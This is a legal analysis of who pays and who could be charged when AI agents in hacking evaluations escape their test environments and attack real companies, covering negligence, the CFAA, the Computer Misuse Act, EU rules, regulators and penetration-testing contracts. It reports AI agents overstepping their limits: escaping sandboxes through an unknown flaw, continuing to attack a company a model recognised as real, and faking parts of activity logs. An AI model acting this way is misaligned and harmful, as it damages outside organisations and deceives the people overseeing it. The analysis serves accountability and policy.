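Trespass to chattels is the tort of intentionally interfering with someone else's movable property, and American courts have applied it to computers. In the leading case, *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), former Intel employee Kourosh Hamidi had sent six waves of critical emails to thousands of the company's staff. Intel argued that reading and blocking them had wasted its employees' time. The California Supreme Court ruled against Intel by four votes to three. It held that the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor stopped them from working properly, and that lost staff time was not harm to the computers.

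Under *Hamidi*, most of the smaller complaints from 2026 would fail, because a server scan, a few failed login attempts and a day spent reading logs would not be enough to support a claim. An attack that deleted records or took a website down could be enough.

Intent is a further problem for the claimant. Hamidi meant to send his emails to Intel's computers, whereas Irregular's engineers meant the model to attack an invented company on machines set up for the purpose. A mistake about who owns a thing is usually no excuse for choosing to interfere with it, but here the model, not a person, chose the real company's computers. No court appears to have decided whether a model's choice can count as its operator's intention. Lowenstein Sandler thinks that whether an agent understood it was acting on real systems could become one of the most important factual questions. In a trespass case, it may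 matter more whether a human at either company knew and let the run continue.

Victims may also have civil claims under anti-hacking statutes, though *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's liability under the federal statute as an open question when the intruder is an autonomous agent.

### The evaluator, the developer or both

An evaluator is liable for its own carelessness and, like any employer, for its employees' carelessness at work. If Irregular agreed to seal its environments and left them open, it is an obvious defendant.

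The victim can also sue the developer for its own carelessness. A victim suing Anthropic could say that the company told Claude, without checking, that it had no internet access, removed the filters that would have blocked the attacks, and left the evidence unread in its files for months. Anthropic would answer that testers have to remove the filters to learn what a model can do, and that it relied on a specialist to contain the test. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* observes that the two companies jointly created an environment that differed from what the model was told, and that neither noticed before the test began. A jury that saw the facts that way would probably find both companies at fault.

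If only the evaluator was careless, the developer generally isn't liable for that negligence if it hired the evaluator as an independent contractor, because an independent contractor decides how to do the work. An outside evaluator with its own staff, methods and machines would normally be an independent contractor.

A developer can lose this protection by choosing a plainly incompetent evaluator. It would be hard to show that Irregular was one, since several leading developers had hired it and Robinson says investors valued it at $450 million in 2025. The developer can also be liable if it kept control over part of the work and used that control carelessly. The second argument fits AI evaluation better because the developer usually decides which safeguards to remove, can cut off the model, and may write the prompt.

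The most ambitious argument relies on a rule about work that carries a special danger unless someone takes precautions, such as demolition beside a busy street. A person who hires a contractor for such work can be liable to bystanders even without being careless. In *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), the California Supreme Court explained that courts had created this rule so that innocent bystanders would not have to depend on the contractor's ability to pay. The same concern arises when a small evaluator tests models for much richer companies. A hacking test also differs from other software work because it carries the danger that the agent will attack a real company.

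The developer would reply that courts developed this exception for physical work and physical harm, and that a properly sealed test endangers nobody. The second point is weaker, because the exception covers demolition even though a demolition site is also safe for passers-by if the contractor takes every precaution. On the first point, a judge might hesitate to extend the exception to lost data when the claimant can argue instead that the developer misused the control it had kept.

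### Weak security and the division of the bill

The defendants will probably also argue that the damaged organisation was partly at fault. Irregular has already pointed to the weak security of the company with the shared name, and it says that in one run a model went on to another website with a similar name and found publicly posted login details. In a negligence case, California reduces a claimant's compensation by the claimant's share of the fault. The security vendor whose scanner exposed its credentials could face the same argument, because running malicious packages safely is its business.

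One weakness of this defence is that people who test hacking agents for a living know that many systems on the internet are poorly protected. If most leading models could easily have broken into the company, as Irregular says, a break-in somewhere was more foreseeable once the connection was open. Weak security might reduce the compensation, but it would probably not defeat the claim.

When two defendants cause a single loss that nobody can reasonably divide between them, many states make them jointly liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from either. California keeps this rule for financial losses, including repair costs. The defendant that pays can then claim the other's share.

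Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault for the furniture retailer's loss to the evaluator, 30% to the developer and 10% to the retailer. The retailer's $900,000 claim falls to $810,000. It can collect all of that from the developer, which can then ask the evaluator for $540,000. But if the evaluator has only $100,000, the developer ends up bearing $710,000, although its own share of the fault was worth only $270,000. (This assumes that no contract between the two firms says otherwise.)

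In states that have largely abolished joint liability, such as Florida, the victim bears the shortfall if the evaluator can't pay its full share. The retailer would get $270,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the evaluator, or $370,000 in all. In California, the developer would bear the shortfall instead.

### Should care matter at all?

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this to abnormally dangerous activities, with blasting as the standard example. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how likely and how serious the harm is, how common the activity is, and whether reasonable care would remove the risk.

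The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models gives the best support for applying strict liability to hacking tests. OpenAI had not given the models direct internet access, but they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another program. If capable models can escape from environments built by careful engineers, an outsider could suffer serious damage without being able to prove that anyone was negligent. Hacking tests on frontier models are also rare, and the companies that commission them benefit from the results, so it seems fair for those companies to pay for the accidents.

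One argument against strict liability is that most of the known incidents were avoidable. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a dangerous chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness. Irregular's open connections look similarly preventable. Strict liability might also discourage developers from commissioning tests that protect the public. And because it mostly covers physical harm, it might do little for a claimant who lost only data.

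For now, the reply is probably strong enough to defeat a strict liability claim over an accident like Irregular's. It could weaken as models improve. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents, but that this may stop being true for stronger models. A claimant's lawyer would quote that statement if another model escaped.

### English and European law

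English negligence law would raise many of the same questions. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), its best-known case on financial loss, a contractor's digger cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It did not recover the £1,767 profit it lost on four more batches that it could not start without electricity, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

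It is uncertain whether deleted data is more like the spoiled metal or the missing batches. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage because altering files had changed the magnetic particles on a disk. In 2014 the same court decided that a person could not physically possess a database. In a negligence case, the claimant would rely on *Whiteley* and the defendant on the 2014 decision.

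English law gives less help against a developer that was not itself careless. A person who hires an independent contractor can be liable for the contractor's especially dangerous work, but since *Biffa v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008) only if the work is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. A hacking test that can be made safe by isolating it would not qualify. England's main rule of strict liability for dangerous activities also covers only things that escape from one piece of land and damage another.

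Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, so it comes too late for this year's incidents. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but it would help few victims of escaped tests.

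Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so companies such as Hugging Face cannot. It covers death, injury, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. A person might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but not if it only copied their data.

A manufacturer also isn't liable if it never put the product on the EU market or into service. A company puts a product on the market when it first supplies it commercially in the EU, and into service when it first uses it there in the course of business without having supplied it before. An unreleased model that runs on American servers appears to meet neither test. A developer might say the same about a released model with its safeguards removed, and UK AISI notes that the configurations it tested are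 not commercially available. The claimant could answer that the underlying model is on sale and only its settings differ. The claimant would have a stronger argument if the company ran the test inside the EU, because that might count as putting the model into service. The EU's courts have not yet considered these questions. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so many victims will have to rely on national negligence law.

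### Suing a government evaluator

The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 removed most of the British government's immunity from tort claims, so a victim can sue the government in an English court for its officials' carelessness much as it would sue a company. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the claim would be against that department. AISI's published criticism of its own decisions would help the claimant, but the July test seems to have left little damage to claim for.

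An American victim might prefer to sue at home, but foreign states are generally immune there. US law makes an exception for some torts that cause damage in the United States. In 2017, a federal appeals court refused to apply it when a Maryland man accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware. The court required the whole tort to happen in the United States, and part of this one had happened abroad. If AISI's agents damaged an American programmer's project from machines in Britain, the programmer would probably face the same problem. Another exception, for a state's commercial activities, might be worth trying, but a government safety test isn't obviously commercial.

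An organisation that CAISI harmed would sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act. It must first file a claim with the responsible agency within two years, and can go to court if the agency denies the claim or fails to decide it within six months. A judge hears the case without a jury, and the organisation cannot rely on strict liability.

The act also protects officials' discretionary decisions, meaning choices that involve judgment about public policy. If a CAISI engineer left a connection open by mistake, the victim could probably sue. But if CAISI weighed the danger to outsiders and opened the connection anyway to make the test realistic, the government could argue that this was a protected policy choice. An admission like AISI's, that it knowingly accepted a risk, would strengthen a negligence claim against a private company but might give the US government a defence.

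### The likely defendants

After a break-in like the Irregular one, the victim would probably sue the evaluator and the developer together. It has a plausible negligence claim against each, and the developer is much more likely to be able to pay the whole judgment. The evaluator may also be harder to bring to court. Irregular is based in Tel Aviv, so an American court would first have to decide whether the firm's American business gives the court authority to hear the claim.

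Several developers' models attacked the company with the shared name, so it might be able to sue more than one developer, but it would have to identify them. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported in August that Irregular would not say whether other clients had the same problem. Apart from whether data counts as property, the most useful question a court could settle for this company is whether a developer is liable for an evaluator's mistake when the developer itself wrote the prompt and removed the safeguards.

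In a case like Epoch's, the evaluator is the natural defendant, especially if it knew about the first attack before the later ones. Epoch AI identifies Trajectory Labs as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose and no special immunity. The model's developer would be much harder to sue unless it had helped design the test or had learned of the attacks.

Epoch probably lost only its staff's time, and it would struggle to recover damages for it in California under *Hamidi* and the economic loss rule. If the agents had deleted one of Epoch's datasets, the case would be worth bringing, and a court would have to decide whether carelessly destroying data counts as property damage.

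## Is it a computer crime when nobody meant to attack a real system?

An unintended attack by an AI agent probably isn't a crime under current American or British law if nobody at the evaluator or the developer knew what the agent was doing. Hacking statutes mainly punish people who enter a computer knowing they have no permission. It could be a crime if staff saw an agent inside a real company's system and let it continue. This matters for who pays because the main American statute also lets victims sue.

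### What the American statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. Under the Act, it is a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act covers practically any computer connected to the internet, including many outside the United States.

Other offences deal with damage, which means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Deleting a company's records would qualify, whether or not data counts as property. The most serious of these offences requires a person to cause the damage intentionally. Of the two lesser ones, one requires recklessness, meaning that the person consciously ignored a serious risk, and the other requires only that the person caused damage and loss.

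Cohen and colleagues think the recklessness offence could fit a company that switches off a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software and leaves it able to reach the internet. But the offence also requires the person to have intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. An engineer who leaves a firewall open hasn't intentionally accessed the computer of a company she has never heard of.

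The two cases Cohen and colleagues rely on don't resolve this difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program unintentionally disrupted computers across the early internet. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a claim proceed over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to update the car. Neither Irregular nor AISI meant its agents to enter a stranger's computer, although AISI deliberately left its connection open.

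### Whose intent counts?

At a Senate hearing in September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incident. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the remark and agrees that a human who did the same things would almost certainly face charges.

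The substitution matters because American law usually attributes an employee's intent to the company when the employee commits a crime at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. If courts treated AI agents the same way, they would have to ask what the model believed. A model that believed its target was simulated would resemble a penetration tester who breaks into the wrong server by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote that its target was a real company and continued anyway, would look guilty. Mythos 5 would be harder to judge, because it rarely acknowledged during the PyPI incident that the evidence was real.

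Courts would have to go well beyond existing law to treat an AI agent as the offender. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) defines a "person" to include companies and other legal entities, but software is neither. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, as saying that an agent's intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". An appeals court ruled in August that Amazon was unlikely to win a CFAA claim over Perplexity's shopping agents, but the Independent Tribune points out that those agents were acting for human users.

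California's own hacking law may be easier to apply to agents. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI broke it by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing them "to be accessed". The quoted wording describes someone who sets an agent running, at either a developer or an evaluator. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

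### What if staff saw the logs?

Suppose an engineer reads and understands that the agent has entered a real company's database, but leaves the agent running. A prosecutor can now point to a person who knew about the intrusion. The engineer might say that he only failed to stop the agent, and criminal law punishes a failure to act only when there was a duty to act. But he is running the program that carries out each new command, so a court might well treat the later intrusions as his own acts.

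In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep while smoking in a house where he was squatting, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had accidentally created the danger and then knowingly done nothing about it. An evaluator's staff could be in a similar position once they realise that an agent has escaped.

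An evaluator can have the logs without knowing what is in them. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the Supreme Court required a person to believe that a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Failing to read a large archive of transcripts doesn't meet that test, though muting an alarm that had already reported a strange external address might.

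LASST's suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is more cautious, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the escape. That would suggest knowledge if OpenAI ignored the signs, but only negligence if it missed them. OpenAI says it didn't learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

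Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that after several such incidents, another one must at least be "knowing". This seems too broad, because under the usual American definition a person knowingly causes a result only if they are aware that it is practically certain. Irregular's simulations reached real systems so rarely that even a batch of several thousand would probably produce no incident. Kajunju's argument would be stronger against someone who repeated AISI's July test unchanged. Mythos 5 went out of scope in about a fifth of its 43 runs, and at that rate the chance that another 43 runs would all stay in scope is below 1 in 10,000.

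### Can the victim sue under the hacking statute?

A victim can sue an evaluator or developer that violated the CFAA. Like a prosecutor, the victim must prove that the access was intentional, but only on the balance of probabilities. The victim must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year or one of a few other harms, such as physical injury.

The furniture retailer's $900,000 would easily qualify, because "loss" under the CFAA includes the reasonable cost of responding to the break-in, assessing the damage and restoring data. Epoch AI could perhaps count its staff's time too, which it could not do in a negligence claim. The CFAA's requirements for the defendant's state of mind are much stricter than its requirements for loss.

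The victim must sue within two years of the intrusion or of discovering the damage. A company that learned of a break-in from Anthropic in July 2026 might have until July 2028.

The statute also bars claims under it for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A developer could argue that a complaint about a reckless model is really about badly designed software. An evaluator that only misconfigured a network would have more trouble using this bar, because configuring a firewall isn't obviously design or manufacture. The bar doesn't affect ordinary negligence claims.

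### British law

Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers anyone who makes a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing the access is unauthorised. The person need not intend to access any particular computer, so an evaluator couldn't defend itself just by saying it had a different target in mind. Its better defence is that it thought the agent could reach only practice machines, which the evaluator had permission to attack.

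Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or its data, or is reckless about doing so. "Causing an act to be done" counts as doing it, which fits cases where an AI agent carried out the act. But the person must know at the time that the act is unauthorised, so carelessly leaving a connection open isn't enough here either. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, compared with two under section 1. An agent that only copied data would normally raise a question under section 1, while one that deleted records could raise questions under both sections.

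In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds no sign of the intent that section 1 requires, and asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. Such an offence could cover evaluators as well as developers. The existing act applies to people who work from Britain, including AISI's staff, and to foreign evaluators whose agents enter computers there. It does not give victims a right to sue.

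### Does good-faith research cover it?

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

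An escaped test fits this definition badly. The agent enters the stranger's system to find a flag, and the evaluator wants to learn about the model, not the stranger's security. An evaluator could reply that its work helps defenders in general and that it designed a sealed environment to avoid harm. AISI could not easily make the second argument about its July test.

The exemption would rarely decide a case. If nobody knew that the agent had escaped, the prosecutor would already struggle to prove intentional access. If staff knew and let it continue, they could hardly call the intrusion good-faith research. Another part of the policy protects evaluators more, under which the department won't charge someone for unauthorised access unless that person knew the facts that made it unauthorised.

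The Justice Department's revised charging policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) points out that the policy doesn't affect civil claims. Penetration testers instead rely on written permission from the system's owner, but an outside party whose system is damaged by a test has never given that permission.

### Has anyone been charged?

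As of early December, no prosecutor appears to have charged a company or an engineer over the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face did contact law enforcement, according to the legal news site Above the Law. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer Martin when he asked in August whether law enforcement had contacted them.

Federal officials have shown little interest in a test case. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. Leonard Bailey, a former prosecutor who helped write the Justice Department's good-faith policy, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. Michael Zweiback, also a former prosecutor, told Tucker that the department could make an example of a company whose reckless testing caused substantial damage.

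In June, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer". Cohen and colleagues think this increases the risk for companies that test agents. But the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), changes prosecutors' priorities but not what they must prove. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy could change the law itself by extending the CFAA to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). That phrase could easily describe an evaluator that runs agents on its own machines.

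### Who has to report a break-in?

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, told lawmakers in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, reports that lawmakers had narrowed a provision on hacking to apply only when there was physical harm.

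KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking, but its agents also faked parts of their activity logs. To be covered, the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it isn't clear that it did in this incident.

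SB 53 places its reporting duty on developers, so Irregular would have no duty to report under it even if it discovered a break-in first. The EU's AI Act likewise requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally their developers, to report serious incidents involving those models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face. However, the EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

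Data breach laws usually place the duty to notify on the organisation that held the personal data, which here is the victim. California, for example, requires a business to tell residents when an intruder has acquired certain unencrypted personal information. The victim can't do this until it knows about the intrusion, and the developer or evaluator may be the only one that can tell it.

GovAI recommends that reporting rules also cover near misses and incidents during evaluations. OpenAI has promised its own framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). If a rule covered only developers, a break-in could still go unreported when an evaluator discovered it and didn't tell its customer. Lawmakers could address this by requiring whoever discovers the break-in to notify the victim directly.

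### What can regulators do?

Regulators can often act without proving that anyone meant to hack. California is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which can apply to a commercial evaluator as well as a developer. The state has sued only OpenAI's two main entities and 100 unnamed defendants, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). OpenAI is also under investigation under Alabama's consumer protection laws, according to an August announcement from the state Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

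*GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general also told OpenAI that month to preserve its records. In a letter to the company, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. A regulator could make the same criticism of Irregular.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC can also pursue for-profit evaluators for unfair or deceptive practices, but generally not genuine nonprofits or government institutes. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, so an order about future conduct is more likely.

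The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting on December 4. The AI Act lets it fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluator that only tests someone else's model isn't a provider. Some lawyers think even developers may escape fines because the act exempts some research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

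No regulator appears to have imposed a penalty over the incidents by early December. A fine would normally go to public funds rather than to the damaged company. Whether the fined company could claim the fine on its insurance is a separate question.

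## How do security testing contracts divide the risk?

Penetration testers are paid to break into their clients' computers, and testing firms have had decades to develop contracts for tests that go wrong. Usually, the client accepts most of the risk of a test that stays within the agreed limits, and the tester is liable for a small, capped share of the cost of its own mistakes. This suits both sides fairly well because the client owns most of what the test might damage. Third parties are covered mainly by the client's promise to pay their claims, which usually doesn't apply if the tester was at fault.

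### Permission to attack

A penetration test without permission is a crime, so the two sides first write down what the tester may attack. They often start from the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2008. Federal buyers still use it. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a purchasing template from May 2025, includes it among the standards for penetration tests.

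The guide includes a model set of rules of engagement, the written agreement that sets the limits of a test. The two sides name every tester and agree on the test's hours and equipment. They list the addresses the tester may attack and put those it must leave alone, such as a payroll database, on an "exclude list". They also agree on what would stop the test, whom the tester would call and how the test could resume. The leader of the test team and a senior manager of the client both sign the agreement.

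NIST also recommends that testers log every command with a timestamp, partly so that they can respond if someone later accuses them of breaking something. If the test includes entering a building, the testers carry a signed letter to show the police. Under the terms of NCC Group, a large British testing firm, testers show this letter only if somebody challenges them (*Service Module Physical Testing Services*, 2024).

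The client's signature helps only if the client had the right to give permission. Many companies run their software on machines owned by someone else. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, consent has to come from a person entitled to control access. NIST advises testers to get written consent from the owner of any outside network involved.

Testing firms generally make the client responsible for getting permission to test. Under NCC Group's *Service Module Security Testing Services* (2024), the client confirms that it has the consent of its internet provider, its software vendors and the owners of its equipment. ITL (2022), which sells testing to British public bodies, requires customers to promise that they own the network outright. Rapid7's *Master Software and Services Agreement* contains a similar promise about every address the customer targets.

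Hosting companies differ in what they require before a test. NCC Group asks for three weeks' notice if the client's systems are on Rackspace servers shared with other customers, presumably because a careless test could affect those customers. According to NCC Group's *Example authorisation form*, Microsoft no longer requires advance approval for tests on its Azure cloud. The form also lists the internet addresses the testers will use and warns the client that activity from any other address is not authorised testing, but an outside company that finds an intruder in its logs does not have this list to check.

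### Claims from outsiders

NCC Group's *Service Module Continuous Penetration Testing Services* (2026) requires the client to indemnify the firm against third-party claims that result from the testing, except to the extent that they result directly from the firm's own breach of the agreement. NCC Group kept this wording when it revised the document in June.

Suppose a bank hires the firm for a $200,000 test, and a tester breaks into the furniture retailer's ordering system by mistake. If the bank had listed the retailer's address as its own, the tester attacked what the bank said to attack, and the bank would have to cover the retailer's $900,000 claim. If the tester mistyped the address, the firm probably broke its promise to use reasonable skill and care and would have to pay the claim itself. The retailer could sue the firm in either case.

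Other firms treat wrong addresses similarly. Coalfire, an American firm, disclaims responsibility in its *Requirements & Assumptions* for the consequences if the client supplies inaccurate addresses. A clause in Law Insider's database of real agreements, listed under *Common use of TESTING SERVICES Clause in Contracts*, requires the client to indemnify the tester if the client's wrong information causes "a third-party System to be penetrated". Pentest Limited, a smaller British firm, demands less of the client. Its *Terms & Conditions* require the client to compensate it for third-party claims only if they arise because the client failed to get consent from its hosting companies, agree on a date or make backups.

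Testers promise much less in return. NetSPI's *Master Services Agreement* (2024) contains an indemnity for third-party claims that result from the tester's wilful misconduct or gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than the ordinary kind. The indemnity applies only to work on the client's premises, and only to death, injury or damage to the other party's tangible property. Most hacking tests happen remotely and put data at risk, so it would not help a bank facing the retailer's claim. The bank could still sue NetSPI for breaking the contract, but the liability cap would limit what it could recover.

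It is unclear whether NCC Group's terms cap the client's indemnity. The firm's general terms limit "each party's total liability", and the exceptions don't mention the indemnity, so the bank could argue that it never has to pay more than the limit. NCC Group would answer that its testing module takes priority over the general terms and requires the client to indemnify it "in full". If the limit were $1 million, the dispute wouldn't matter for a $900,000 claim, but for a $5 million claim it would determine whether the bank had to pay more than $1 million.

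### Caps, exclusions and insurance

NCC Group's *Short Form Terms and Conditions for the Supply of Services* (2024) limit liability to 150% of the fees or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is £1 million in the UK, $1 million in the United States and €1 million in the Netherlands. NetSPI limits its liability to 12 months' fees. The *Standard Terms and Conditions* (2025) of Coalfire Federal, Coalfire's affiliate for government work, set the same limit. The *Network and Web App Pen Testing Terms and Conditions* of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, exclude liability for any act or omission and offer only a refund for work the Center didn't do.

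The table applies these terms to the bank's $200,000 test, assuming that the bank paid the whole fee within the year.

| Tester | Cap on what the client can recover | Most the bank could recover |
|---|---|---|
| NCC Group, US terms | 150% of fees or $1 million, whichever is greater | $1 million |
| Pentest Limited | 200% of the charges | $400,000 |
| Coalfire Federal | 12 months' fees for the order | $200,000 |
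| NetSPI | 12 months' fees for the service that caused the loss | $200,000 |
| Center for Internet Security | Refund for services it did not perform | Nothing, if it did the work |

The fee is a poor guide to how much damage a test can do. A $20,000 test can take down the same database as a $200,000 one, but under a cap based on 12 months of fees, the client would recover a tenth as much. NCC Group's fixed minimum avoids this problem.

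The exclusions can matter more than the cap. Every firm in the table rules out compensation for lost profits and lost data, except the Center for Internet Security, which disclaims everything. NCC Group also excludes the cost of restoring data. If the bank paid the retailer $900,000 and asked NCC Group to reimburse it, the firm could argue that much of the bill was for restoring data. The bank would reply that it was claiming for its debt to the retailer, not for its own data, and a court could reasonably accept that.

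This exclusion is less harsh on NCC Group's client than it looks, because the client must back up its data before the test begins and can therefore protect itself cheaply. Nobody warns the furniture retailer to back up its data.

Some contracts make exceptions for leaks of the client's information. Coalfire Federal's cap and exclusions don't apply if it breaches confidentiality, so a client could claim the full loss if Coalfire leaked its secrets. Other contracts set a second, higher cap for data breaches, which lawyers often call a super-cap. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, found no super-cap in Rapid7's. G-Cloud, the framework through which British public bodies buy cloud services from firms such as NetSPI, lets the buyer set a separate limit for damage to its data, and the government's terms take precedence over the supplier's. All of these exceptions protect the client's information,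 so they would not normally cover a customer list stolen from a third party.

Clients often require insurance as well. Coalfire Federal commits to at least $5 million of professional liability insurance, which covers claims that its work was faulty, and $1 million per occurrence of general liability insurance. It also promises a $10 million umbrella policy, but that adds coverage only to the general policy, not the professional one. According to TermScout, Rapid7's contract requires no insurance.

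A firm has reason to buy $5 million of insurance even when its client can normally recover only $200,000, because the cap doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality or to claims by third parties.

### Terms that courts refuse to enforce

Pentest Limited claims in its terms to set out its entire financial liability to both the client and the client's internet provider. Under the privity rule, a provider that never accepted those terms could ignore them.

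Courts also strike down some limits on a tester's liability to its own client. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, which is why NCC Group and Pentest Limited both make that exception. Other limits on liability for negligence must be reasonable. If a business caps its liability at a fixed sum, the court considers what the business could afford to pay and whether it could have bought insurance.

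In *St Albans v ICL*, a council set a local tax too low because ICL's software had overstated the number of people who would pay it. The council lost about £1.3 million, but the contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance, and in 1996 the Court of Appeal agreed. A tester with a £20,000 cap and a £5 million policy could face the same argument. The cap would be more likely to hold against a large company with its own lawyers, since English judges are reluctant to release experienced businesses from terms they negotiated.

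American courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, but many won't in cases of gross negligence. NCC Group's US terms choose New York law, as the Center for Internet Security's normally do. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a company that monitored fire alarms ignored signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper. New York's highest court held that a contract could not excuse gross negligence or limit damages for it to a nominal sum. The Center for Internet Security's total disclaimer would therefore probably fail in a case of gross negligence. NCC Group's $1 million cap might survive, because $1 million is more than a nominal sum.

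The definition of gross negligence varies between states. New York requires something close to recklessness, while in California a lack of even scant care is enough. A tester that forgot a basic check might therefore lose the protection of its contract in California but keep it in New York. In 2007, the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence after a girl drowned at a city camp. In 2025, it held that businesses cannot cap damages for wilful injury either, though they can still limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract.

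Courts normally refuse to enforce an indemnity for the cost of someone's deliberate wrongdoing. If a tester's staff realised they were inside a stranger's system and carried on, the client could refuse to pay.

### The testers who went to jail

Iowa's court administration hired Coalfire to test its security. Early on September 11, 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, and an alarm went off. The rules of engagement allowed them to pick locks, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*. They showed deputies their authorisation letter, and the deputies confirmed it by telephone. The sheriff then arrived and arrested them, objecting that the courthouse belonged to the county and that he had not authorised anything.

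The two men spent about 20 hours in jail on felony burglary charges, with bail set at $100,000. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass, and KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that they dropped the case on January 30, 2020. DeMercurio and Wynn sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. More than six years after the arrests, Dallas County settled for $600,000, as Goodin reported in *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* (2026).

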